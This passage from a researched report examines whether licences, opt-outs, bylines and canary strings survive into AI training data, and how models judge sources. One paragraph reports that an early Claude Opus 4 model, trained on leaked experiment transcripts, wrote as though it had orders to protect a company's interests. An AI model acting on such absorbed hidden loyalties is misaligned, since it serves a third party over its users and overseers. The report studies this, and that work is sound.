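A licence on a whole corpus can also be mistaken for a licence on the pages in it. FineWeb, Dolma and several other web corpora use the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By). As Kandpal and colleagues point out, this licence covers only the database that the developers assembled, and the copyright in each page stays with whoever held it before. If FineWeb contains the rival's story, ODC-By doesn't give anyone permission to reprint it.

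A dataset's licence may not cover the text it contains. HPLT (2023), a European project that publishes multilingual web text, states in its dataset licence that it doesn't own any of the text and that its CC0 licence applies to "the actual packaging". *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed German text, excludes datasets where only the collection or its metadata has an open licence, which rules out most web-crawled datasets.

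### Licence labels on datasets and models

Licence information can disappear each time people repackage a dataset, train models on it or build software on those models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) measured how much survives. The audit linked datasets to the models trained on them, and those models to applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. It then selected the 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application were each labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, which are three popular software licences.

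These licences let people redistribute a work as long as they pass on its licence text and notices. The team used a scanner that compares files with a library of licence texts, and counted a licence text as present if at least 90% of it appeared. They also looked for a copyright notice, such as "Copyright 2024 Organization Name".

| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
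|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the websites' designs explain much of the gap. A licence file at the top of a project is standard on GitHub. On Hugging Face, which hosts the datasets and models, people choose a licence in the metadata and rarely add its text.

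For the few datasets and models that had both, the team then checked whether their copyright notices reappeared further down the chain. Models preserved the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 dataset-to-model links (27.6%), and applications preserved the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.8%).

The 27.6% is based on very few cases, and the matching was literal, so a credit in different words counted as lost. It also isn't a rate of lawbreaking, because courts haven't settled whether a model must carry the notices of its training data. The figure for applications needs care too, because the team identified them by code that loads a model by name. Such code often downloads the model only when it runs, so the project may contain no copy for a notice to accompany. The audit's findings in the table are more reliable. A missing licence text doesn't make an "MIT" label false,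 but it leaves the label as the only evidence of the licence, and people further down the chain can't pass on a notice they never received.

Those labels are often missing or wrong. The audit's main forerunner is *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), a journal article from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI and legal researchers. An earlier version, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gives detailed counts for 1,858 finetuning datasets. The researchers traced each dataset back to its creators and compared the licence they found with those listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that links papers to datasets.

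GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. Tracing the licences by hand cut that share to about 30%. Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites' labels were too permissive in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Those figures include missing licences, so a dataset whose creators forbid commercial use counts as too permissively labelled if the site lists nothing.

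The researchers also disagreed with many existing licence labels. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, and the researchers agreed about 176 of them, or 38%. The figure was 67% for GitHub and 89% for Papers with Code. Some of the disagreement comes from treating OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which is disputable. But the researchers attribute the errors largely to contributors who mistook the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data, much as someone might mistake a photograph's licence for the article's.

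### Where a recovered licence ends up

A recovered licence is normally stored as a field in the dataset record. C5 puts it in columns beside the text, and the Common Pile puts it in each document's metadata, so the model still isn't trained on it.

There are a few exceptions. Of the open-access books, the Common Pile's developers kept only those with an open licence statement in their opening or closing pages, so the statement is probably still in the training text. But they stripped the standard header and footer from Project Gutenberg's public domain books. For a small set of news sites that publish under open licences, they put the title and byline at the start of each article. If the Courier were one of those sites, Dana Okafor's name would be in the training text, but "CC BY 4.0" would be only in the metadata.

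## Do opt-out signals keep text out of training?

A developer can search an archived page for a licence that was on the page. The most common opt-out signal is in a separate file, robots.txt, which the site's owner can change at any time. A new rule can turn crawlers away from then on, but it doesn't affect copies already collected or copies on other people's sites.

### A rule that starts on the day of the visit

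Suppose the Millbrook Courier reported the closure of the Eastgate bridge in 2019, and opted out five years later:

```
May 2019     robots.txt admits every crawler; Common Crawl copies the story
June 2024    the Courier adds a rule against CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler
July 2024    CCBot reads the new rule and stays away
March 2025   a developer builds a corpus from every crawl since 2013
```

The corpus includes the 2019 story. CCBot followed the robots.txt in force on each visit, but the stored copy has no flag to alert the developer to the 2024 opt-out.

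The IETF's draft extension for usage preferences has the same limit, because a new preference applies to a page only once a crawler has fetched the page again. Illyes and Thomson also specify that pages closed to a crawler have no usage preference. If the Courier blocks CCBot entirely, CCBot never fetches the bridge story again, so it never picks up a `train-ai=n` for it. The Courier would have to let the crawler back in to register that preference, and even then it would apply only to the new copy, not to the one from 2019.

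Most opt-outs are recent. According to the trade publication PPC Land, 5% of the thousand biggest websites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, in August 2023, and more than 35% did a year later. FineWeb's crawls run from 2013 to 2024, so most of them predate that rise.

Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, accuse technology firms of sometimes ignoring site owners' access signals and of hiding where their crawlers come from.

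### Applying the rules of 2025 to older copies

A developer can still check whether a site has opted out since the crawl. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this for FineWeb-Edu. They looked up each site's robots.txt rules as of January 2025 and dropped documents that those rules closed to AI crawlers. They checked the rules for eleven named crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl, and for the wildcard that addresses all crawlers. The filtered corpus had 8% fewer tokens.

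News, science and health sites lost the most documents. Among the 50 sites with the largest losses, medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central lost about 10 billion tokens, maths and science sites such as Stack Exchange about 1.4 billion, and news sites such as the New York Times and the BBC about 1 billion. The overall mix of topics hardly changed, although the share of news articles fell a little and the share of personal blogs rose.

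Fan and colleagues then measured the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on the full corpus and one trained on the filtered corpus. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of each. Across ten standard benchmarks, the full-corpus model averaged 42.5 and the filtered-corpus model 42.8, so there was no gap. They trained a third model without any of 1,158 news publishers' sites, which removed about another 4% of the tokens, and it averaged 42.6.

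In narrower tests, however, the model trained on filtered text did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on questions that people had altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues think that the excluded science and medical sites supplied many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims.

To test the subjects separately, they took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained versions of it on 100 billion more tokens. One version got only filtered text. Each of the others also got the excluded sites from one subject.

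| Sites restored | Test | Filtered text only | With those sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Questions from Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Medicine | Questions from biomedical research | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Medicine | Public health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | School and college science | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only the medical result stands out. Restoring medical sites raised the two medical scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points, while restoring news or maths sites moved them by 1.1 points at most, which gives a rough idea of the noise. But in a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, restoring medical sites did not raise the biomedical research score. There were also about ten times as many medical tokens to restore as news tokens, so the experiment can't show whether medical sites are harder to replace or whether excluding them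 simply removed more text.

Fan and colleagues' models are very small by current standards. Larger models memorise more, so the gap could be wider for them. It could also widen as more sites opt out, since the experiment tested only the rules in place in January 2025.

### Copies on sites that haven't opted out

Removing over a thousand news publishers made little difference partly because other sites carry the same articles and facts. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for documents that shared a 50-word passage with documents from three of the excluded sites.

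| Excluded site | Matching documents, full corpus | Matching documents, filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Filtering out the New York Times lowered the share of documents with Times passages by only a quarter. The team read the remaining matches and found that many were republished Times articles. One was on a personal blog, and another was part of an opinion piece quoted on a British entertainment site. Neither site blocked the crawlers, so a filter based on robots.txt lets both through.

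The matches for the other two sites are weaker evidence of leakage. Medical Xpress republishes press releases and agency stories, so the matching text might come from the original, on a site that never opted out. The matches with Stack Exchange were mostly passages that users had quoted from elsewhere, including a verse of Poe's "The Raven". However, a search for identical passages misses every rewritten article, so it undercounts the ways facts from an excluded site can reach a model.

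The Courier's robots.txt covers only its own site, so the licence that lets blogs reprint its stories also weakens the opt-out. If deduplication keeps a reprint and discards the original, a filter that applies robots.txt afterwards will not remove the story.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the filter changed what models learned from the Times. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions that asked for an article's real continuation and 1,000 about facts in the articles. The model trained on the full corpus got 50.6% of the continuations right, and the model trained on filtered text got 48.6%. On the facts, the scores were 28.9% and 27.5%, where guessing would give 25%. They conclude that compliance reduces both memorisation and knowledge of the articles. An effect in that direction is plausible, but with 1,000 questions in each test, differences this small could easily be chance, and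 both models did little better than guessing on the facts. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, answered 91.7% of the factual questions correctly without seeing the articles. It may have been trained on the Times, learned the same facts from other sources, or been good at eliminating wrong answers.

### The dispute over Common Crawl's archive

A publisher could avoid relying on developers' filters by getting its old pages deleted from Common Crawl's archive. The New York Times asked for this in July 2023, and that November a Times spokesperson said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about 50% of its members' content was gone.

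In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that the archive still held large quantities of articles from both. According to PPC Land's account of the investigation, the file system's logs contained no sign that anyone had modified a content file since 2016. Reisner also found that Common Crawl's search page returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. More than 1,000 other domains had the same problem in some crawls, and at least one publisher had taken the result as proof of deletion.

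Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*. Skrenta denied lying to publishers and explained that the archive's WARC files are immutable, so nobody can edit them without breaking their integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools. On this account, a "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl generates its indexes, not what it stores. Skrenta added that nobody at Common Crawl had ever described removal as instantaneous or complete.

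Both sides agree that the old copies are still in the raw files, which is what matters most for training. They disagree about whether Common Crawl misled the publishers. Skrenta's explanation accounts for the search results, but it is hard to reconcile with a lawyer's statement that half the content had been removed. Reisner asked where that figure and similar ones came from, and got no answer. Keeping the files immutable is also partly a choice, since an archive can withdraw a file and publish a replacement, though doing so has drawbacks.

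The dispute has since moved to who should have to act on an opt-out. In a submission to a UK government consultation, Common Crawl (2024) argued that the duty should fall on whoever trains on the data, not on the archive that collects it. This argument has some merit, because the archive has many uses besides AI, and deleting a page from it wouldn't remove that page from existing corpora. But developers can't act on objections they haven't heard of. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a registry of the legal opt-out requests it had received, because many users of its data were unaware of them.

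*US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that a single registry entry from the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, covers more than 900 news websites. A developer could filter an old corpus against that list much as Fan and colleagues did with robots.txt, and with far less work. But the registry is separate from the data, so a developer who never checks it will still train on those pages.

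Publishers want more than a registry. News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* demands that Common Crawl ban AI uses in its terms and remove pages on request. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, another US trade body, sent a cease-and-desist letter with similar aims. Tobitt reports that the letter alleges Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying, then later said it couldn't, citing the cost of overcoming technical problems. Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says it is still refining the registry.

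### Consent signals in an image dataset

Images can have more kinds of opt-out signal than text, in more places. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for these signals in CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs taken from Common Crawl's pages. Each row contains a caption and the image's address, but not the image, so anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them.

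The team examined English-language subsets, the larger of which had 47.7 million downloadable images. They checked a random sample of 955 images for watermarks by hand. They also checked the site terms and robots.txt of the 50 domains that hosted the most images in a smaller subset.

| Signal | Rate |
|---|---|
| Copyright notice in the caption | 0.21% of images |
| Copyright notice in text visible in the image | 0.08% of images |
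| Copyright field filled in, in the file's EXIF metadata | 2.28% of images |
| Watermark | 11% of the sample (95% confidence interval 9–13%) |
| Site terms that prohibit scraping | 60% of images from the top 50 domains |
| robots.txt that shuts out GPTBot entirely | 48% of images from those domains with a robots.txt record |

EXIF is a standard format for information that cameras and editing programs store in an image file. From the first three rows, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 122 million images in the full dataset have some kind of copyright notice. Very few have notices in more than one place. In the smaller subset, the three searches produced 123,843 hits on 123,096 different images, so a developer who checked only captions would miss over 90% of the images with notices.

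Watermarks are more common, and they are hard to lose because they are part of the picture. Models therefore train on them too, and some image models reproduce them. But software is bad at finding them. The best of the four detectors Lee and colleagues tried on the sample found 59% of the watermarked images, and about half of its detections were wrong. A detector that scored 97 out of 100 on a standard test set scored 47 on these images, largely because it mistook any text in a picture for a watermark.

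The figure for site terms is uncertain because CommonPool keeps the address of each image but not of the page that displayed it, and many websites serve their pictures from another company's servers. Content delivery networks and website hosting services account for about 46% of the images from the top 50 domains. If the Courier kept its bridge photograph on Amazon's servers, the dataset's row would lead to Amazon's terms and have no connection to the newspaper. Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets include the page's address.

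They also found about 314,000 images on hosts that blocked CCBot completely, even though Common Crawl respects robots.txt. They suspect that the owners added the rule after the crawl, as the Courier did in 2024. Alternatively, CCBot may never have had a reason to check the image server's rules, because it fetched the page and CommonPool's developers took the image's address from the page's HTML.

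Each new user of CommonPool downloads the images afresh, but this often doesn't give the owner another chance to refuse. Rules against AI crawlers usually name them, and the download program doesn't identify itself as GPTBot or CCBot, so those rules don't apply to it. Rules addressed to all crawlers do apply, but among the images whose hosts had such a rule, only 3.9% were on hosts that barred all crawlers from the whole site.

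### Marks inside the file

A mark embedded in a file avoids some of these problems because it travels with the file. Illyes and Thomson expect embedded preferences to be effective for this reason, but their draft doesn't define any, since each file format might need its own method. Some embedded marks already exist, such as EXIF fields. Vaughan describes another, a Creative Commons licence that can be stored in a media file's metadata and stay with the file when people copy it.

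Content credentials, the signed C2PA manifests introduced earlier, are also usually stored inside the file. Lee and colleagues didn't look for them, so their EXIF figure doesn't show how many images had credentials or how many had lost them before download. Any that remain are likely to be lost when a developer prepares the images for training. Image models train on pixel values, so software decodes each file into a grid of pixels, normally resizes it, and passes on only the grid. This removes the manifest even if nobody meant to hide where the picture came from. A developer could first copy the manifest into a record field, but it would no longer match the resized picture, because resizing changes the data that the signed hash covers.

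Even an intact manifest may not help an owner who objects to training. As Vaughan points out, C2PA is a system for provenance, not permissions.

### New standards and EU law

The IETF's AI Preferences work is still unfinished. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines only two categories of use, AI training and search, and the August 2026 draft carries a warning that its contents don't reflect a consensus of the working group. According to a meeting summary, the group's chairs pared back contentious terms so that members could agree on a basic version. The companion draft by Illyes and Thomson was due to go forward for approval in August 2026 but was still with the working group in late November.

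The vocabulary gives each use one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown. A document with no statement attached counts as unknown, and Keller and Thomson take no position on whether a developer should train on it. When statements conflict, the most restrictive one applies. Suppose the Courier disallows training on a story and a blog reprints it without a statement. A developer who knew about the Courier's statement would have to treat the story as disallowed to follow the draft, but a developer who had only the blog's copy would treat it as unknown.

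A registry that identified works by their content instead of their address could connect a Times article to a copy on a personal blog. Illyes and Thomson mention this possibility but leave the design to others. It is the only approach in their draft that could catch such a copy.

Really Simple Licensing, a separate standard that reached version 1.0 in December 2025, covers licence terms and payment. To use its simplest form, a site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms, which can include a price. This gives a developer more information than a refusal does, but terms set this way stay on the original site when the text is copied elsewhere.

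EU law gives some of these signals legal force. Under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, a machine-readable reservation excludes an online work from the general permission for text and data mining. Vaughan describes TDMRep, a protocol made for this purpose, whose central field is 1 if rights are reserved and 0 if they are not. The field can go in a file on the site, an HTTP header or the page's metadata. Lee and colleagues describe robots.txt as already enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research, and cite a 2024 judgment from Hamburg.

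Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations made under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. This places a duty on the model's provider, as Common Crawl had urged the UK to do. Article 53 doesn't specify whether a provider has to check for reservations again before training on an old archive, so it's unclear whether the Courier's 2024 refusal covers the copy from 2019.

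## What do models learn about sources when no tags are supplied?

The Courier's byline sometimes reaches the training text, but its licence and opt-out almost never do. A model can still learn a fair amount about newspapers from what people write about them. Suppose the corpus contains Okafor's bridge story, a rival's article that opens "The Millbrook Courier reported on Tuesday", and a forum post complaining that the Courier gets every planning story wrong. To predict the next token well in texts like these, a model has to learn that the Courier is a newspaper, it covers Millbrook, and at least one reader has a low opinion of it.

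Style also provides information about a source. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which rate news sites. Keywords about local news, factual reporting and neutral language tended to go with a rating of "reliable". This would help both the Courier and anyone who can imitate a local paper.

The clearest evidence on when such associations form comes from consumer brands. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tested open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. After pretraining alone, one model had learned which brand people name when they give advice. It continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10.

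Post-training then changed the ranking. In one stage, the model learns which of two answers a judge prefers. In the three pipelines Parikh followed, this stage raised the recommended brand's share relative to the market leader's by 11 to 24 percentage points. The training examples contained almost no brands. In one set of 260,000 pairs, Parikh's search found only three preferred answers that named the recommended brand. Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the other models that judged the answers, but hasn't shown it. If the same is true of news outlets, a chatbot's ranking of them comes partly from the web and partly from post-training on unrelated questions.

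### Knowing a reputation and remembering a source

A model has many chances to learn that Reuters has a good reputation, because thousands of documents mention it, but training doesn't record which document each fact came from. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, argue that because pretraining text arrives without metadata, models must tell sources apart mainly by superficial style, and that what models know is "not cleanly attributed". They didn't test this explanation, but they suggest training with metadata as a possible remedy.

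If someone asks a model when the Eastgate bridge reopened and where it learned that, it may well name the Millbrook Courier. That answer could come from a sentence in the training data that credited the paper, or it could be a guess based on what local papers usually cover, and the user can't tell which.

A model predicts text from beginning to end, so a mark's position also matters. When Okafor's byline is at the top, the model learns to predict the story from her name, which is imitation, whereas the Courier's name in the footer trains it to predict the newspaper from the story, which is much closer to attribution. Measuring how much position matters would take an experiment, and extractors usually drop the footer anyway.

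### How models rank sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models have learned to treat some types of source as more credible than others. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. One table might come from an invented newspaper and the other from an invented social media account. The team compared the probability of an answer with and without the sources:

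source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables alone)

The results are averages over 7,440 pairs, each shown in both orders because models tend to favour one position. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, with named individuals and social media users below them. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with any source to one marked "No source available", and all tended to prefer newspapers with higher circulation.

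The researchers made these newspapers up, so no model could have read about them. The preference must come from what models have learned about newspapers in general, and the Courier would presumably benefit from it even if nobody had ever written about the paper. But repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse the preference.

Models can rate real outlets very far apart in credibility. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed vision-language models screenshots of news articles, changing only the name on the masthead, and asked whether this was a credible news source. In one seven-billion-parameter model, the log-odds of a yes, ln(P(yes)/P(no)), were +6.32 under the New York Times's name, or about 550 to 1 in favour. For the same articles under the National Enquirer's name, they were −4.59, or about 100 to 1 against.

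The model's ranking of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. With so few outlets, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The model also ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, the reverse of the professional ratings. Showing the model only an outlet's logo, without its name, produced a similar ranking.

Liao and Cao then took articles that had warning signs in place of proper sourcing and attributed them to reputable outlets. The model still leaned towards calling the articles credible. In tests on seven models, an outlet's name, logo or web domain could outweigh the evidence in the article, but a named author or the page layout could not. The Courier's masthead may therefore raise a model's credibility rating of the bridge story more than Okafor's byline does.

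The strength of these associations varies a lot between models of the same size. The gap between the highest and lowest outlets was 10.90 in one seven-billion-parameter model and 2.27 in another. Liao and Cao attribute this difference to the pretraining corpus. That's plausible, but the models come from different families and differ in other ways too.

Khan and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models did not reliably connect a source's usual name with other forms of its identity, such as a social media handle. They point out that someone could exploit this by inventing a deceptive identity.

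These preferences affect what people get when a model chooses for them. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as search agents that picked products, hotels or papers to cite. When the better item came from a site the model disfavoured and the worse item, which met one requirement fewer, came from a favoured site, the models picked the worse item about two-thirds of the time. With the sites swapped, they almost never did. Putting a favoured source's label on an item also raised its chances of being picked, so the label itself accounted for part of the effect.

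### Misjudging a source and ignoring a correct judgement

A model can go wrong by rating a source badly, or by rating it well and then not using the rating. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, built a test called Learn2Discern that separates the two. It asks a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. It then tells the model that a named news site gives some other figure, and asks again. The team measured how far the answer moved:

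update = |first answer − second answer|

The study tested 13 models on 132 real news sites in nearly 670,000 trials. It measured each site's reliability with a composite of existing ratings. If models gave more weight to reliable sites, how much they updated on a claim would correlate with the site's reliability. The correlations ranged from 0.019 to 0.06, where chance would give zero. Across all models, popularity had a slightly larger effect (0.07) than reliability (0.03), but both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that improved their answers, but no better at weighing sources.

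Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked models to rate each site before updating. The ratings tracked reliability moderately well, correlating at 0.41 with the composite. The models' updates only partly followed their own ratings, with a correlation of 0.46. Even with this prompt, the correlation between updates and actual reliability was only 0.089.

This test was designed so that good and bad sites were equally likely to supply a false figure, so a model could ignore the site's name without losing accuracy. But the models weren't told this, and in a survey of 299 American users, most agreed that a model should update more for a reliable source.

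Differences in test design may explain why these correlations are near zero when Schuster and colleagues found a clear ranking. Their models had to choose between two claims about invented people with only the sources to go on, and those sources were as different as a government registry and a stranger. In Learn2Discern, every source was a news site and the model already had its own answer.

Ahdritz and Kleiman made the task easier by warning models to disregard untrustworthy sources. They generated documents about fictional subjects in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit and a fan-fiction site, and labelled each with a web address. The table gives the error rates when the untrustworthy source was fan fiction.

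| Task | Error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fan fiction answers the question | Model answers instead of abstaining | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | Model doesn't give Britannica's figure | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Model writes a summary from both | Fan fiction's claim appears in it | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always followed Britannica when it directly contradicted the fan fiction, yet nearly half of o3's summaries included the fan fiction's claim. When asked separately, all the models could identify the better sources. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included the point that fan fiction isn't a factual source, but its summary named a grant programme found only in the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman think that models identify bad sources well enough but have trouble not copying from whatever text they are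 given.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and reasoning models generally did better than others, so current models may make fewer such errors. But Song and colleagues' results from October 2026 suggest that the wider problem of over-reliance on a source's name persists.

Small models may give some weight to a suggestion no matter who makes it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and replaced the professor with a friend or a dog. All three versions shifted the answers of models with two to three billion parameters. The professor had the most effect, and the friend and the dog had nearly equal effects. Two models moved substantially towards the hint even when the prompt stated that the predictor was right 25% of the time, or never. On a question with four options,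 a hint from the first predictor provides no information, and a hint from the second is evidence against the suggested answer.

Larger models can make good use of a source's track record when they see one, but they do so unevenly. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models read twenty weeks of river forecasts by two villagers, one right 18 times and the other 10. On new forecasts, every model gave the better forecaster 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence on a 100-point scale. The record had a much smaller effect on how much the models believed that forecaster's claims about spirits.

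All of these experiments identified the source in the prompt. They measure how a trained model treats labelled information in its prompt, but they don't show whether the model absorbed more from good sources during training. A model might rate the Courier well above an anonymous forum and still have learned the forum's wrong date for the bridge's reopening.

### Canary strings

Models learn some provenance signals as part of the text itself. The best-documented example is the canary string, a unique run of characters that researchers put in test questions so that developers can find and remove the questions before training. Otherwise a model might score well because it had memorised the answers. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this works only if developers look for the string and remove the questions containing it.

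Models have often memorized canary strings. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could all reproduce the string from BIG-bench, a large set of language tests from 2022. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in November 2025, could also reproduce it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* interpreted Gemini's ability to do so as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of test data.

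A model's ability to recite the canary string proves only that some text containing it got into the training data. The string also appears in blog posts about testing, as *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes, and a Google employee confirmed that the company searches for the test questions themselves instead of the string. A filter like that could remove the tests and leave the posts. The result is more puzzling for Anthropic, whose public statements often imply that it does filter on canary strings.

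*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses a canary string to find out which text leaked. The string appears in the public repository and on every question in an unpublished set. If a model reproduces the string, its developers probably crawled the repository. If they never had access to the repository, the private questions have probably leaked. The check allows for a changed or missing character, because a model may memorize the string imperfectly.

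Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a case in which training text lost the information that explained it. Researchers had published about 150,000 transcripts of experiments in which a fictional scenario had Claude's developer working with a chicken company called Jones Foods. The transcripts got into Opus 4's pretraining data without the instructions that set up the fiction, and an early version of the model sometimes wrote as though it really had orders to protect Jones Foods' interests. Further training removed most of this behaviour, and Anthropic began adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. Labelling the transcripts as fiction might have helped, but whether such labels change what models learn is a separate question.

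### Watermarks and licence notices

Image generators can learn a watermark in much the same way. Picture agencies print the same mark across huge numbers of preview images, so a model trained on them can learn to reproduce it. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled in November 2025 that early versions of Stable Diffusion had infringed Getty's trade marks, in a limited number of cases, by producing pictures with its watermarks. The model had learned the mark's appearance but not its meaning, so it falsely labelled pictures as Getty's when Getty had never owned or sold them.

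Models can also recite licence notices from code. Programmers often put a notice at the top of each file, so these notices are among the most repeated text in any collection of code. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) examined a sample of 381 snippets that models had memorised and found that 277 contained documentation, a category that includes licence information.

Attaching the right notice to the right code is harder. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) recounts complaints that GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, reproduced copyrighted code while naming the wrong author and the wrong licence. That evidence is old and anecdotal, but one would expect this error from the training data. The same notice appears above millions of unrelated functions, so it carries little information about any of them. It also comes before the code, so a model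 gets training in writing code after a licence but hardly any in naming the licence of code it has just written.

A user may not notice when generated code needs a licence. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) looked at copyleft code, which people may reuse only if they share their own version on the same terms. A single request to ChatGPT was unlikely to return such code, but the likelihood rose when the user's file already contained more of the original project. A programmer who accepts one copied function may then receive others.

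Developers who want reliable attribution generally look it up outside the model. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes a search tool that checks generated code against the training dataset and returns likely matches with their origin. *CodeGenLink* (2025) is another tool for finding the likely origin and licence of generated code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) still calls attribution a significant challenge. Its system also searches the training corpus after the model has written the code, and its main limitation is that the corpus must be available.

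Even a copyright notice in the prompt may have little effect on what a model does. In *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave six models passages from books, news articles, scripts and software manuals, some marked "All Rights Reserved", and asked for copies, paraphrases or translations. Most of the models rarely refused. Refusing isn't always right, since a user may have permission or a legal exception may apply, but the result shows that a model can have read many copyright notices without learning to act on them.

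### Which marks have a route in

Without tags, a model learns a source mark if the mark is part of the text or picture and occurs often enough. Mastheads, stock watermarks, standard licence notices and the BIG-bench string meet both conditions. Okafor's byline on one story is part of the text but occurs too rarely. If she has written for the Courier for twenty years and other sites quote her by name, a model may learn who she is, but probably not which facts it got from her.

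A model can learn about marks that never become tokens, such as the Courier's HTTP header and robots.txt rule, only indirectly, from text that describes them. If journalists report that the New York Times blocks OpenAI's crawler, a model trained on those reports can learn that the Times has opted out. It learns this as an ordinary fact about the newspaper, and may be able to state it even after training on copied Times articles.

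## What does a model gain when each training document carries its source?

Some marks are missing from the training text only because nobody puts them there. A developer can add them by copying a record field, such as the page's address, into the text before training. The Courier's name then appears with every Courier article, even if the extractor dropped the byline and the footer. A source tag is a short string like this that names a document's source or type.

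The idea goes back to CTRL, a 2019 language model. Keskar and colleagues put "control codes", such as the name of a website, in front of its training documents so that a user could later type a code and get text of that kind. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether a model trained with such tags does better at ordinary tasks, where nobody types one.

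### The MeCo procedure

Their method, MeCo (short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown"), has two stages. For the first 90% of training, software puts the site's domain name in front of each document. The Courier's article would look like this:

```
URL: www.millbrookcourier.example

Council votes to reopen Eastgate bridge. By Dana Okafor. The council ...
```

As usual in metadata conditioning, the loss covers only the tokens after the tag, starting with "Council". In early trials, Gao and colleagues found that including the tag's tokens in the loss slightly lowered the model's scores.

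The last 10% of training is the cooldown, which uses documents without the tag. Nothing else in the training schedule changes. During the cooldown, the Courier's article would start at "Council votes". This prepares the model for untagged text, since most people won't put a domain name in front of their questions.

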